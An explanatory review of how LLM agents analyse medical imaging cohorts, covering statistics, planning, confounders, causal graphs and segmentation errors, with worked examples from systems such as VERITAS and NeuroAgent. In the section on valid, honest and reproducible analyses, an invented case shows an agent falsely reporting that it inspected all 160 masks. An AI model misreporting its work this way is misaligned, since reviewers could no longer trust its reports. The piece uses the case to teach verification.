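# Statistical analysis of medical imaging cohorts by LLM agents and what can be verified about the results

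## How language-model agents analyse imaging cohorts

An imaging cohort is a group of patients with medical scans and accompanying records such as diagnosis, age or survival. Researchers use these cohorts to test hypotheses about disease, such as whether people with Alzheimer's disease have a thinner cerebral cortex than healthy people of the same age, or whether patients with larger brain tumours die sooner. Such a study takes several kinds of expertise to pick the right patients, outline the organ or tumour on every scan, turn the outlines into numbers, choose and run a statistical test, and interpret the result. Since about 2024, research groups have been building systems in which a large language model (LLM), the type of program behind ChatGPT, does some or all of these steps from a request in plain English.

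A language-model agent produces a patient count, a p-value, a chart and a paragraph of conclusions, much as a human study would. The output looks like this whether or not the analysis was done correctly. Anyone who wants to rely on the conclusions therefore needs to know where each step could have failed and whether an outsider could detect the failure afterwards.

### From scan to number

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) or computed tomography (CT) scan is a three-dimensional grid of small boxes called voxels, each with a brightness value. To measure a structure such as a heart chamber, software needs a segmentation mask, a file that marks every voxel in the structure with a 1 and all others with a 0. Experts can draw masks by hand, slice by slice, and neural networks can now draw them too.

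An image-derived measurement is a number that software computes from a scan, usually through a mask. Volume is the simplest. If one voxel covers 0.01 mL and the mask marks 12,000 voxels, the chamber holds 120 mL. Ejection fraction (EF), a standard measure of how well the heart pumps, needs two masks per patient, because the left ventricle is fullest at one moment of the heartbeat (end-diastole) and emptiest at another (end-systole). With EDV and ESV for the volumes at those two moments,

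EF = (EDV − ESV) / EDV

so a ventricle that shrinks from 120 mL to 50 mL has an ejection fraction of 58%.

### From numbers to evidence

Suppose a researcher has an ejection fraction for each of 60 people, 30 with a heart disease and 30 without. The two averages will differ a little even if the disease doesn't affect the heart's pumping, because any two groups of 30 people differ. A hypothesis test measures how easily chance could have produced the difference. Its main output is the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no difference in the wider population. By convention, researchers call a result with p below 0.05 statistically significant. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the hypothesis is wrong.

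A p-value is also a poor guide to the size of an effect, because even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant in a large enough sample, so researchers report an effect size too. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures the typical spread of individuals within a group. Researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In survival studies the effect size is normally a hazard ratio, the death rate in one group divided by the rate in the other. A 95% confidence interval gives a range around the estimate. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

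Power is the probability that a study of a given size detects an effect of a stated size. It matters most when a test result is non-significant. With 30 patients per group and a true effect of d = 0.5, the test statistic (the observed difference divided by its standard error) would centre on about 1.9, just below the significance threshold of about 2.0. About 48% of such studies would detect the effect, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that the effect is absent. With a true effect of d = 0.8, the statistic would centre on about 3.1 and power would rise to 86%.

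### What makes a language model an agent

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an LLM agent when a program runs it in a loop. The model writes a command or code, the program executes it, and the model reads the output before writing the next step. If the code crashes, the model reads the error message and can try again.

In imaging, the agent's code mostly calls other software. *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026), a review from November, describes the LLM as a flexible controller that works out which specialist tools to call and in what order. A language model can therefore run an analysis of three-dimensional scans even if it cannot process them itself. A segmentation network processes the voxels, while the LLM works with file names, tables and log messages. Because the agent may never view the segmentation masks, it can miss a bad one. A mask that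 covers half the wrong chamber still yields a volume in millilitres, and that volume may look plausible.

The agent's code usually runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that protects the rest of the computer by limiting what a program can access and how long it can run. The sandbox's designers can also control where the data come from by giving the agent a short list of approved functions for fetching patient data and masks, and treating any other way of getting them as a violation.

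### One complete run

*VERITAS* (Stoffl, Wiestler and Paetzold, April 2026) presents a system that takes a hypothesis and an imaging dataset and returns a verdict without human intervention. The paper includes the intermediate steps of a run testing the hypothesis that patients with dilated cardiomyopathy have a lower left-ventricular ejection fraction than normal controls. In dilated cardiomyopathy, the left ventricle stretches and pumps weakly. The scans came from ACDC, a public dataset of heart MRI from the University Hospital of Dijon with 150 patients in five groups of 30.

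VERITAS divides the work among several agents, each an LLM with its own standing instructions. A Principal Investigator leads the discussion and decides whether the question can be answered with the data. A Medical Imaging Specialist chooses the structures to segment and looks up how many patients are available. A Statistician picks the test and computes power, and a coding version of the Statistician writes the analysis script. A Critic reviews the work during the two phases that involve code. In the published run, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, ran the Principal Investigator, the Medical Imaging Specialist and the coding Statistician. The smaller GPT-5 Mini ran the Critic and the Statistician used in discussions. Both models have since been superseded.

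The run went through four phases.

Phase 1 produced the analysis plan, which specifies the patients, measurements, test and covariates (other variables, such as age, that the test should account for). The Principal Investigator fixed the formula for ejection fraction, ruled out any substitute measurement and recommended a comparison without covariates. The Imaging Specialist confirmed that the segmentation software supported a structure named "left heart ventricle" and that each group had 30 patients. The Statistician proposed Welch's t-test, which compares two averages and allows the groups to have different spreads, and calculated a power of 0.48 for a medium effect of d = 0.5. This is below the usual standard of 0.80, but VERITAS treats power as advisory, so it continued. Phase 1 output a short structured file listing the two groups, the structure, the two moments of the heartbeat, the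 measurement, the test and the power. An ordinary program without an LLM checks such a plan against the dataset's own list of groups and fields before any other step.

In Phase 2A, the segmentation phase, the agents turned the plan into a request that named each patient, structure and moment. SAT, a neural network that segments whatever structure a text prompt names, then drew masks of the left ventricle for all 60 patients at both moments. The next phase received a database of these masks.

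Phase 2B was the statistics. The coding agent wrote a Python script that loaded each patient's two masks through the approved functions, computed the volumes, checked them for impossible values (a ventricle that holds more blood after contracting than before, for example) and applied the formula. VERITAS allows up to eight executions of code per round and twenty minutes per phase, and returns errors to the agent for revision. The script saved these results:

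| | Dilated cardiomyopathy | Normal controls |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 30 | 30 |
| Mean ejection fraction | 18.6% | 61.2% |
| Standard deviation | 8.2 | 5.3 |

The difference is −42.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −46.1 to −39.1), with a p-value of 7.33 × 10⁻²⁹. A reader can check the t statistic and Cohen's d with a calculator. The standard error of the difference is √(8.2²/30 + 5.3²/30), or about 1.78, and dividing −42.6 by 1.78 gives about −23.9. The script, which used unrounded values, reported t = −23.83. Dividing the difference by the pooled standard deviation of about 6.9 gives roughly −6.2, close to the reported Cohen's d of −6.15. These checks show that the reported numbers are consistent with each other, but not that the masks outlined the right chamber.

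In Phase 3 the agents read the saved statistics, discussed them and issued a verdict on the hypothesis, which could be yes, no or inconclusive. In this case they all agreed on yes. VERITAS also requires the agents to choose an evidence label, and here they chose "supported". The evaluation software computes its own evidence label by applying a fixed rule to the p-value, the direction of the effect and the power. Stoffl and colleagues withhold this label from the agents so that they can compare it with the verdict. Only the computed label is assigned without the agents' judgement, but it still depends on statistics produced by the agents' code.

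The result adds almost nothing to medical knowledge, because the people who assembled the dataset had already sorted patients by ejection fraction, the quantity the agents compared. *Databases*, the web page on which the Lyon imaging laboratory CREATIS describes ACDC, defines the dilated-cardiomyopathy group as patients with an enlarged ventricle and an ejection fraction below 40%. The normal controls had to have an ejection fraction above 50%, according to *Stability of dynamic radiomics features in cardiac MRI under noise*, which used the same data. CREATIS's *Classification rules* add that patients with borderline values should not go into any one class, which kept doubtful cases out of the gap between the groups. With groups selected this way, one would expect an effect as large as the one the agents found, which was almost eight times Cohen's benchmark for a "large" effect.

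The example is still useful as a control hypothesis, meaning one whose correct answer the tester knows in advance. If VERITAS had found no difference here, something in the pipeline would have been broken. A correct yes is less informative, because a language model could have given it from textbook knowledge without opening a scan. The means and masks are better evidence that the pipeline measured anything. Harder control hypotheses are a better test of reliability, and across all the testable ones, the majority verdict of the GPT-5.2 version was right 81.4% of the time.

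### Other systems

Some of these systems read raw scans, while others start from a table of measurements that someone else has made. Their conclusions may be about a single patient or a cohort.

*VoxelPrompt* (Hoopes, Butoi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early agent for analysing raw brain scans. To measure how much a single patient's tumour has grown between visits, the agent writes code that segments the tumour on each scan, reads the result, computes the change in volume and reports it in a sentence. Hoopes and colleagues trained the language model from scratch together with the image networks, and they note that it is useful only for the kinds of tasks it was trained on.

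*LesionAgent* (2026), a much newer system with the same kind of input and output, follows a patient's tumours over successive CT scans. It runs on Claude Opus 5.5, but a fixed program that applies a clinical guideline makes the final judgement on whether the disease has responded to treatment. Its results suggest that performance depends heavily on the software around the model. With the same LLM and segmentation tools, the general-purpose coding agent Claude Code scored 41% at detecting lesions and LesionAgent scored 78%, measured by F1, which penalises both missed lesions and false detections.

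MESHAgents, described in *Multi-Agent Reasoning for Cardiovascular Imaging Phenotype Analysis* (Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), analyses ready-made measurements of the heart and aorta from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Specialist agents for the four heart chambers and two parts of the aorta discuss which measurements are associated with which factors in a person's life and health until they agree, usually within ten rounds. The system lists associations across the cohort, without being given a single hypothesis to test, and suggests confounders, which are variables that influence both sides of an association and can create a false one. The agents searched for patterns in 26,893 participants, and Zhang and colleagues then tested the findings on 38,309. The second group contains the first, so this was not an independent replication. Because the agents started from finished measurements,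 they also could not detect a faulty segmentation mask. A more recent system for heart measurements, *CPAgents* (2026), uses MESHAgents as a baseline.

*NeuroAgent* (Zhong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that, like VERITAS, aims to go from raw scans to cohort statistics, and tests it on data from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a long-running American study. A planning agent works out which kinds of scan a request requires, and separate agents for each kind write code that calls established packages such as FreeSurfer, which measures the thickness of the cortex. Processing one person's scans takes four to eight hours. For the main statistical demonstration, however, the agent took 68 thickness values per person for 1,601 people from an existing FreeSurfer summary table from the University of California, San Francisco. It found thinner cortex in people with Alzheimer's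 disease, but this result is evidence only about how the agent matches records and runs statistics, not about how it processes images.

More neuroimaging projects have followed. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents Brain Researcher, a Stanford-led platform. *The AI Neuroscientist* (2026), from Yale, describes an agent that helps researchers explore small datasets through conversation. So far, it has been used for one technique, which measures brain activity with near-infrared light.

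A general-purpose agent can also attempt this kind of analysis. In *Evaluating Agentic AI for Autonomous Hypothesis Generation in Clinical Datasets*, Hamdan and Hamdan (2026) gave ChatGPT's agent mode a public dataset on brain metastases from lung cancer. They asked it to find an association by itself, choose a suitable test and propose a hypothesis. After they refined the prompt with guardrails against invented findings, the agent reported that the dominant lesion was significantly smaller in patients who were positive for PD-L1. PD-L1 is a protein on tumour cells that helps doctors choose immunotherapy. They reviewed the finding by hand and confirmed that it was statistically significant.

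The strength of the finding is hard to judge because the abstract of *Evaluating Agentic AI* contains no sample size, test name, effect size or p-value. Readers cannot repeat even the pocket-calculator check that the VERITAS output allows. ChatGPT also tested its hypothesis on the same records that suggested it, whereas VERITAS had its hypothesis before it analysed the data. Reanalysing ChatGPT's records can confirm the calculation, but not that the pattern exists in other patients. Hamdan and Hamdan present the association as a starting point for research.

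| | Conclusion about one patient | Conclusion about a cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from raw scans | VoxelPrompt, LesionAgent | VERITAS, NeuroAgent (as designed) |
| Starts from ready-made data | | MESHAgents, NeuroAgent's cortical-thickness demonstration, the ChatGPT trial (no segmentation step reported) |

### Valid, honest and reproducible

Whether to trust an agent's analysis depends on three properties. An analysis is valid if its method answers the user's question, honest if the report matches what the agent did, and reproducible if repeating it gives the same result. Some invented cases show that an analysis can have any two of these properties and lack the third.

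Suppose a user asks an agent whether smoking shrinks the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. The agent compares 80 smokers with an average age of 71 to 80 non-smokers with an average age of 48 and finds smaller hippocampi in the smokers. Its report gives both ages and mentions that the test did not adjust for them. Rerunning the saved code gives the same p-value. The analysis is honestly reported and reproducible but not valid, because the hippocampus also shrinks with age and the comparison cannot separate the two effects. Rerunning the code would not reveal this problem, so someone who knows that age matters has to check whether the plan accounts for it.

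A second agent, given the same question, adjusts for age correctly, and its code also gives the same answer every time. The agent reports that it inspected all 160 masks for errors, but it opened none. The masks happen to be good, so the analysis is valid and reproducible but not honest. Honesty here means that the report matches a record of events, and the term implies no view on whether a language model can intend to deceive. To catch the false statement, a reviewer would need a log of the files the agent opened, in addition to the report and code.

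The last agent uses a sound method and describes it accurately, including the name of the online service that drew the masks. Two months later, the company that runs the service replaces its segmentation network. A colleague then repeats the analysis step by step and gets slightly different volumes and a p-value of 0.07 instead of 0.04. The original work was valid and honest but is not reproducible, which the colleague discovered only by rerunning it.

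## Turning a hypothesis into a cohort and an analysis plan

The agents had little to decide in the ejection-fraction run, because the hypothesis specified both patient groups and a measurement with a standard formula. Most hypotheses leave more open. "Larger brain tumours shorten survival" doesn't specify which patients to include, whether "larger" refers to the whole tumour or only the part that takes up contrast dye, or whether to adjust for age and surgery. Adjusting for a covariate such as age means comparing patients who have the same value of it, usually by adding it to a regression model. Before running a test, an agent has to decide whether the data can answer the question, whom to include, what to measure, which test to use and which covariates to adjust for. Planning mistakes are hard to spot afterwards, because an agent can carry out every later step correctly and still answer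 the wrong question.

### The plan and its validator

The cardiac plan filled only a few of the fields in VERITAS's plan file. A harder example comes from the benchmark's second dataset, UCSF-PDGM, which holds MRI scans of 501 patients with glioma, a brain tumour that pathologists in this dataset grade from 2 to 4 by aggressiveness. The hypothesis was that among grade 4 patients, a chemical mark on the MGMT gene is associated with longer survival after adjusting for age and for how much of the tumour the surgeon removed. The GPT-5.2 agents restricted the cohort to grade 4 and named survival time and survival status as the outcome. They chose Cox regression, which estimates a hazard ratio while adjusting for covariates. The covariates were already specified in the hypothesis, so the agents didn't have to choose them. They left the list of anatomical structures empty because the question needs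 no image measurement. The analysis included 378 patients, 217 of whom died, and gave a hazard ratio of 0.71.

A validator checks that each plan contains the required fields and that the groups, imaging time points and patient records it names exist in the dataset. Stoffl and colleagues report that 98.0% of planning runs passed with GPT-5.2, and 97.3% passed with smaller open models (GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-Coder-30B) that a hospital could run on its own computers. Most of the failed runs produced badly formed files.

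*SurroPilot* (2026), a platform for analysing clinical trials, has a similar safeguard. A language model recommends covariates, and an automatic inspector compares each one with the uploaded dataset to catch invented or misnamed variables. Neither program can check whether an existing variable belongs in the analysis. For the smoking question in the previous section, both would accept a plan that left out age. A high pass rate therefore shows that the agents can fill in the form, but not that their plans answer the right question.

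### Questions the data cannot answer

Five of the 64 benchmark hypotheses cannot be tested with the data provided. One is that patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle, have a larger left atrium than normal controls, but the heart dataset has masks only for the two ventricles and the heart muscle. The other four involve blood pressure, heart-muscle strain, tumour location and a type of diffusion scan that the agents cannot access. The correct response is for the agent to mark the hypothesis as untestable, list what is missing and stop.

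The agents tested each hypothesis ten times. With GPT-5.2, all 50 runs ended with the evidence label "invalid", which Stoffl and colleagues count as 100% recognition. The local models reached 74%. These rates probably overstate the agents' recognition, because the evaluation software also assigns "invalid" when a run crashes or produces unusable statistics. In nine of the 50 GPT-5.2 runs and 16 of the local runs, the agents still gave a verdict. On the left-atrium question, the local models' most common verdict was "no". A reader would take that to mean the atrium is not enlarged, but the dataset has no reference mask of the left atrium.

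An ordinary program could catch much of this. The plan validator's published list of checks covers groups, time points and patient records but not anatomical structures, which the Imaging Specialist agent looks up. Comparing the planned structures with the dataset's label list would stop the left-atrium plan, whichever model wrote it. A plan to measure heart-muscle strain is harder to catch, because the check requires knowing that strain can't be obtained from masks of a chamber at two moments.

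None of the five hypotheses tests a case where every field exists but the data are still insufficient to answer the question. If all the smokers in a cohort were over 65 and all the non-smokers under 50, no adjustment could separate the effect of smoking from that of age without assuming how the hippocampus shrinks between those ages. A better model might detect this problem, but solving it would require data from different patients.

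Adding more criticism to the agents' discussions can also make their results less accurate. When Stoffl and colleagues let the Critic agent join the planning and interpretation discussions of the local version, it raised unfounded doubts about feasibility, and the agents marked testable hypotheses as untestable or switched to substitute measurements. The share of runs with the correct evidence label fell from 63.4% to 53.2%. How often agents recognize untestable hypotheses therefore means little without knowing how often they wrongly mark testable ones as untestable.

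### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Choosing covariates depends more on knowledge from outside the dataset than any other part of planning does. Adjusting for a variable can help or harm the analysis, depending on how that variable is causally related to the exposure (the suspected cause) and the outcome.

In the smoking example, if age influences both who smokes and how large the hippocampus is, it is a confounder and the analysis should adjust for it.

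A mediator lies on the path from exposure to outcome. Gim (2026), in *Development of an LLM Framework for Clinical Hypothesis Testing using Multimodal Data*, gives an example with measurements from retinal scans. People with insulin-treated diabetes scored 0.086 log units lower than healthy people on a test of seeing faint contrasts in dim light. They also had a thinner layer of light-sensing cells. In a linear model the total difference splits into two parts:

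total effect = direct effect + (a × b)

Here a is the effect of diabetes on layer thickness, and b is the effect of thickness on vision among people with the same diabetes status. Their product is −0.015, about 17% of the total, which leaves a direct part of about −0.071. Gim calls these associations rather than causal effects because each person was measured only once. They still show why the decision to adjust for thickness depends on the question. An analyst who wants to know how much worse people with diabetes see should use the total, −0.086, because adjusting would subtract part of the answer. Adjusting is appropriate if the question is how much of the loss this layer leaves unexplained.

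A collider is a variable that both the exposure and the outcome affect. Adjusting for it or selecting patients by it can create an association where none exists. Suppose that among 1,000 people, 100 have headaches, 100 have memory problems and 10 have both, as expected if the two were unrelated. A hospital scans the 190 people with either complaint. Of the 100 scanned people with headaches, 10 have memory problems. All 90 scanned people without headaches have memory problems, because otherwise they would not have been scanned. An agent that analysed this cohort would find that headaches seem to protect memory. Imaging cohorts are prone to this error because people usually have a scan for a reason, such as a symptom.

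An analyst often cannot distinguish a confounder from a mediator by statistics alone. If an association disappears after adjustment for a third variable, that variable could be a confounder that produced the association or a mediator that carried it. Both structures predict the same pattern in the data, so someone has to know which variable came first.

### The IDH and grade case

An agent made this kind of choice in a failed run that Stoffl and colleagues analyse in detail. The hypothesis was that IDH-wildtype gliomas, which lack a mutation in the IDH gene, have larger enhancing volumes than IDH-mutant ones. The enhancing volume is the volume of the tumour parts that light up on MRI after an injection of contrast dye because their blood vessels are leaky.

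The reference analysis compared the two groups without covariates and found one of the strongest effects in the benchmark, with a rank-biserial correlation of r = 0.71 and p = 9.67 × 10⁻²⁹. An r of 0.71 means that in a random pair with one tumour from each group, the wildtype tumour has the larger enhancing volume about 85% of the time, counting ties as half.

GPT-5.2 got the hypothesis wrong in all five runs examined. In four of them, the agents identified tumour grade as a potential confounder and fitted a regression of log(1 + enhancing volume) on IDH status and grade. The IDH coefficient was β = −0.137 (95% confidence interval −0.643 to 0.368, p = 0.593), and the verdict was "no". The remaining run also appears to have planned to adjust for grade, but a later validator halted it before it reached a verdict. The validator flagged that the results file listed grade as a predictor while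 the plan listed it as a covariate, but did not flag the inclusion of grade in the model.

Stoffl and colleagues diagnose a mediator error. Wildtype tumours are mostly grade 4, grade 4 tumours enhance most, and so adjusting for grade removes the route by which IDH status makes a difference. The time order supports them. IDH mutations arise early in a tumour's development, and a pathologist assigns the grade much later, so grade cannot have caused the mutation. One could argue about the other arrow. Surgeons often take tissue from the enhancing part of a tumour, which means that enhancement might influence the recorded grade and make it partly a collider. But that would be another reason to leave grade out when estimating the total effect of IDH status. (Age might still belong in such a model, since IDH-mutant tumours are more common in younger patients.)

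The diagnosis is less convincing as an explanation of why the adjusted effect vanished. The two variables overlap so heavily that the data contain little information about IDH status within a grade:

| | IDH-mutant | IDH-wildtype |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 2 | 46 | 10 |
| Grade 4 | 28 | 367 |

Apart from 43 grade 3 patients, the adjusted comparison is between 10 wildtype and 46 mutant tumours, and between 367 wildtype and 28 mutant tumours, so the confidence interval is wide. Converted back from logarithms, it runs from about 47% lower to 44% higher (for volume plus 1 mL). A difference that large could matter, so "no" was too strong an answer even to the grade-adjusted question.

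The same benchmark also contains a hypothesis for which adjusting for grade is correct. It states that wildtype status increases the enhancing fraction (the enhancing share of the whole tumour) after grade adjustment. The hypothesis is a positive control, and the reference analysis of 495 patients supports it. This result doesn't contradict the earlier one, because the outcome here is a fraction rather than a volume. The two results show that some difference between wildtype and mutant tumours can remain within grades, and that a rule of never adjusting for grade would not get both hypotheses right.

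The right model depends on what the user wants to know. Read literally, the failed hypothesis is only that one group has larger enhancing volumes than the other, and the unadjusted comparison tests that. A surgeon who already knows the grade and wants to know what IDH status adds needs the adjusted model. An agent cannot tell from the hypothesis alone which question the user means, but the literal reading is the safer default.

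Stoffl and colleagues argue that the case exposes a "fundamental limitation" of current statistical agents, which adjust for potential confounders out of habit, without reasoning about causes. Five runs of one model on one hypothesis are weak evidence for that. The planning prompt also steered the agents towards the error, since it told the Statistician to consider controlling for confounding in regressions on mixed groups of patients. A newer model, or a prompt that asked for the role of each covariate, might do better, but no model can recover an intention that the user never expressed.

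The paper also calls the error a "Table 2 fallacy", but epidemiologists would more accurately call it overadjustment, because the VERITAS agents included a mediator in their model. The term "Table 2 fallacy" comes from a 2013 article by Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland about "presenting and interpreting confounder and modifier coefficients". Many medical papers list every coefficient of a regression in their second table, and the fallacy is to read all of them as the same kind of effect. An example would be fitting a model to estimate the effect of grade, with IDH status as a covariate, and then reading the IDH coefficient as the total effect of IDH. The VERITAS agents built their model to study IDH status and read the coefficient they had meant to read, so a rule against interpreting covariate coefficients would not have caught their error.

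### Leaving the statistics to a fixed engine

One response to unreliable agents is to give the language model less to do, and Gim built a system called LATCH to do this. Gim had found, in a review of an eye-disease study, that defining the cohort and writing the database queries took more than half of the project's time, while the statistics followed a standard pattern. Most of the testing used NHANES, a US health survey, and involved no imaging. For the retinal analysis, LATCH used layer thicknesses that other software had already extracted.

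In LATCH, a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025) first turns the user's question into a structured plan. For each concept in the plan, a search program finds up to 40 similar database variables, and the model picks one. The model then writes a database query that selects the patients and derives any new variables. The remaining steps don't use the model. A fixed program runs one of a small set of methods, such as logistic or Cox regression, and another program records the plan, query, code and results.

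This arrangement prevents the model from inventing a p-value or changing a statistical setting unnoticed. The same table and plan will also produce the same result, except with methods that use random resampling. The table may still contain the wrong patients, because the model wrote the query that produced it and could, for instance, have put people on the wrong side of a cut-off.

To test the system, Gim described the methods of 20 published diabetes studies in plain English and compared the system's results with the published ones. Sixteen agreed on every criterion and four on some. The conditions were favourable because Gim had picked studies with clear methods and spelled out how to compute each derived variable. Even so, one of the partial matches shows that a similar patient count is weak evidence of a matching analysis. The two cohorts differed in size by less than 2% (7,153 and 7,048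 people), but the published odds ratio was 1.7 times LATCH's.

Gim then swapped the language model and kept the rest of the system, including the statistics engine, unchanged. GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, both from late 2025, handled about 95% of the studies correctly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet handled 75%, GPT-4.1 70% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 40%. These differences must come from the translation, since only the language model changed. They also suggest that better models can remove much of this error, and all five models tested are now out of date.

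Other non-imaging systems show the same division. *An LLM-Powered Clinical Calculator Chatbot Backed by Verifiable Clinical Calculators* (Kumar, Seifi and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot connected to fixed medical calculators. For questions in complete sentences, calculation errors fell from 16.8% to zero, but only 86.4% of the answers were correct. *Generating patient cohorts from electronic health records* (2025) describes a system that turns written inclusion and exclusion criteria into database queries. The system identified the right patients with an F1 of 0.75.

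LATCH's engine is fixed, but the covariates still come from the user's request. One of the studies it reproduced had linked low albumin, a blood protein, to diabetic eye disease, and LATCH matched both the patient count (2,964) and the size of the effect. The original study had not accounted for kidney disease, a plausible confounder because it lowers albumin and is itself a risk factor for the eye disease. LATCH repeated the omission, and a person had to identify it. When Gim split the patients by kidney disease, the association was strong in those who had it (odds ratio 0.33) and uncertain in those who didn't (0.75, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.40 to 1.40).

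The planner can at least ask the user when a request is unclear. In a stress test of 100 altered requests, it flagged 89% of those with missing details but only 73% of the ambiguous ones, such as "exclude sick people". *CLARA* (2026), a system for questions about cancer genomics, asks for clarification only when different readings of a question would change the result. An imaging agent could do the same with the IDH hypothesis, where the unadjusted and grade-adjusted readings lead to opposite verdicts. The user would need to choose between them without knowing which one gives the preferred answer, for the same reason that researchers register their plans in advance.

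### Drawing the causal graph first

Stoffl and colleagues suggest that agents draw a causal graph before they choose covariates. The graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect, with no loops. Human researchers already work this way. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026), a software-engineering study, the researchers drew a graph and used a formal rule to find which variables to adjust for. They also included a mediator to estimate the direct effect. Once the graph and the intended effect are fixed, an ordinary program can work out the adjustment set, and a reviewer can dispute a single arrow instead of a whole regression.

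Language models have begun to draw these graphs for medical data. *Expert-Guided g-computation with Large Language Models for Estimating Causal Effects on Timings* (2026) describes a pipeline for studying delays in hospital discharge. The model starts from the events that an intervention would change and those that must happen before a patient can leave, then works backwards to look for confounders. It keeps a variable only if the variable precedes the exposure and causes the exposure, the outcome or both. A fixed program then checks the graph and returns any errors to the model to correct. For the IDH hypothesis, this criterion would have excluded grade, because the mutation comes first. The program can detect a badly formed graph, but it cannot detect that an arrow points the wrong way.

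*CauTion* (2026) points to an earlier method that asks a language model for the direction of one arrow at a time in a causal graph and deduces others from each answer, so one mistake can lead to many wrong directions. Checking the graph against the data helps somewhat. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) combines a language model's knowledge with statistical tests of which variables are independent, and discards test results that cannot all be true together. In its worked example, a test wrongly found that two causes of a collider were independent after adjusting for the collider, and the method recovered the correct graph by rejecting that result.

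Agents do poorly when they have to infer the arrows in a causal diagram by experiment. In the *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (September 2026), the best language model scored an F1 of 31.7% on the arrows, against 23.6% for random guessing and 42.7% for a conventional algorithm. The models tended to draw too many arrows. *Causal Discovery Bench* (November 2026) tested thirteen models on 6,727 simulated problems. On linear problems that could be solved from observational data alone, the agents failed to construct a suitable estimate 80% of the time. Unlike hospital records, the simulations included every relevant variable.

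Both benchmarks also let agents set a variable and observe what changes, which is impossible with a finished imaging cohort. The arrows in an imaging study therefore have to come mainly from medical knowledge, and language models may be better at recalling that knowledge than at inferring the arrows from data. Testing whether the resulting adjustment is right requires a case with a known answer. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (Chou et al., 2026) takes a classic randomised study, replaces its control group with people from general surveys, and compares the agent's adjusted estimate with the experimental result. A randomised drug trial with scans could provide a similar test for imaging agents. The IDH question has no such benchmark, because nobody can assign mutations to tumours at random.

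## How segmentation errors change the statistics

After planning, an agent needs a measurement for every patient, which it gets from a segmentation mask. If the masks are inaccurate, the conclusion can be wrong even when the plan names the right patients and covariates. Random errors make a real difference between groups harder to detect. Errors that are larger in one group than in the other can make the groups appear to differ when they do not.

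### From scanner to spreadsheet

Some errors arise during scanning, before any software analyzes the images. In *A Comparative Study of Consistency on 1.5-T to 3.0-T Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, 30 people were each scanned on three machines. Their mean whole-brain volume was 1,137 mL on the GE machine and 1,184 mL on the UIH machine (the paper mistakenly prints the unit as cubic millimetres). The difference is about 0.45 standard deviations, so a study that scanned all its patients on one of these machines and all its controls on the other could find a nearly medium-sized effect even if both groups had the same average brain volume.

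The offset also depends on the structure. *The efficacy of multisite MRI scanners for total brain volume measurements* reports that, among structures deep in the brain, a scanner with a stronger magnet and from a different manufacturer measured the putamen as 13% larger, the amygdala as 10% larger and the thalamus as 6.6% smaller. Most whole-brain measures barely changed, so a plausible total brain volume is not evidence that the volumes of small structures are correct.

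Software then turns the scanner's raw signal into an image. Accelerated scans record less signal, and a neural network estimates the rest. *Evaluating structural uncertainty in accelerated MRI* (2025) compared brain volumes measured on these images with volumes from full scans and found consistent bias with every network tested. The two networks with the best standard image-quality scores gave volumes with less scatter but more bias. Running the segmentation program SynthSeg in its fast mode added more bias.

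The next step is preprocessing, which for a brain scan usually includes skull stripping (deleting everything outside the brain), registration (aligning the scan with another scan or a standard atlas) and resampling to a new voxel size. The segmentation network receives only the output of these steps. Finally, a program converts the mask into a volume. If resampling enlarges the voxels from 1 mm to 1.2 mm per side and the program still uses the old size, every volume comes out 42% too small. The program must also match each volume to the right person and visit.

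### What the agents' own checks cover

NeuroAgent automates most of this chain. Zhong and colleagues evaluated it with data from 1,470 people in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), of whom 1,000 were cognitively normal and 470 had Alzheimer's disease. If a processing script crashes, the agent can change both the settings and the code before retrying. After a script runs, a validator checks the output folder for the expected file names and header fields.

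The validator checks file structure, not anatomy, so it would pass a correctly named file containing a mask of the wrong region. The retries are also a risk. Scans of shrunken brains or restless patients probably fail more often, so the agent might process more patients than controls with altered settings. A reviewer would need a log of the final settings for each scan to notice this.

The paper's abstract gives a preprocessing correctness of 84.8%, while its conclusion gives 72.7%. The results tables show that both figures come from the same test with different language models. Each model wrote code for 33 preprocessing tasks, and the code had to pass five checks:

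- it parses as valid Python;
- it imports and calls the expected tool;
- it reads from the folder provided;
- it writes to the expected folder;
- it follows the rules of the step, such as file naming.

Qwen3.5-27B passed all five in 84.8% of tasks, equivalent to 28 of 33. GPT-OSS, GLM-4.7-flash and Qwen3-4B each passed in 72.7%, or 24 of 33. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval around the higher figure runs from about 69% to 93%. Newer models have overtaken these open models and would probably write better code, but even a perfect score would not show that the masks or volumes were accurate, because the test does not measure their accuracy.

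The agents did worse at assembling each person's files into one table. The capable models passed all checks in 37.5% to 50% of only eight cases, all with simulated folders. A row that pairs a scan with the wrong visit can list an outdated diagnosis for the patient.

Zhong and colleagues also trained classifiers on the preprocessed data to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. The area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random patient scores higher than a random healthy person, was 0.86 with structural MRI alone and 0.95 when they added clinical records, functional MRI and tau-PET, a scan of a protein that accumulates in the disease. They take these results as a sign that preprocessing preserved the diagnostic signal.

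This result is weak evidence about measurement quality. Only 13% of the patients had a tau-PET scan, compared with 41% of the healthy people, and the system replaced each missing prediction with a fixed neutral value that the final network could learn to recognise. Knowing only whether a person had the scan would separate patients from healthy people with an AUC of about 0.64. A comparison with a manually scripted pipeline would be more informative, but Zhong and colleagues leave that to future work.

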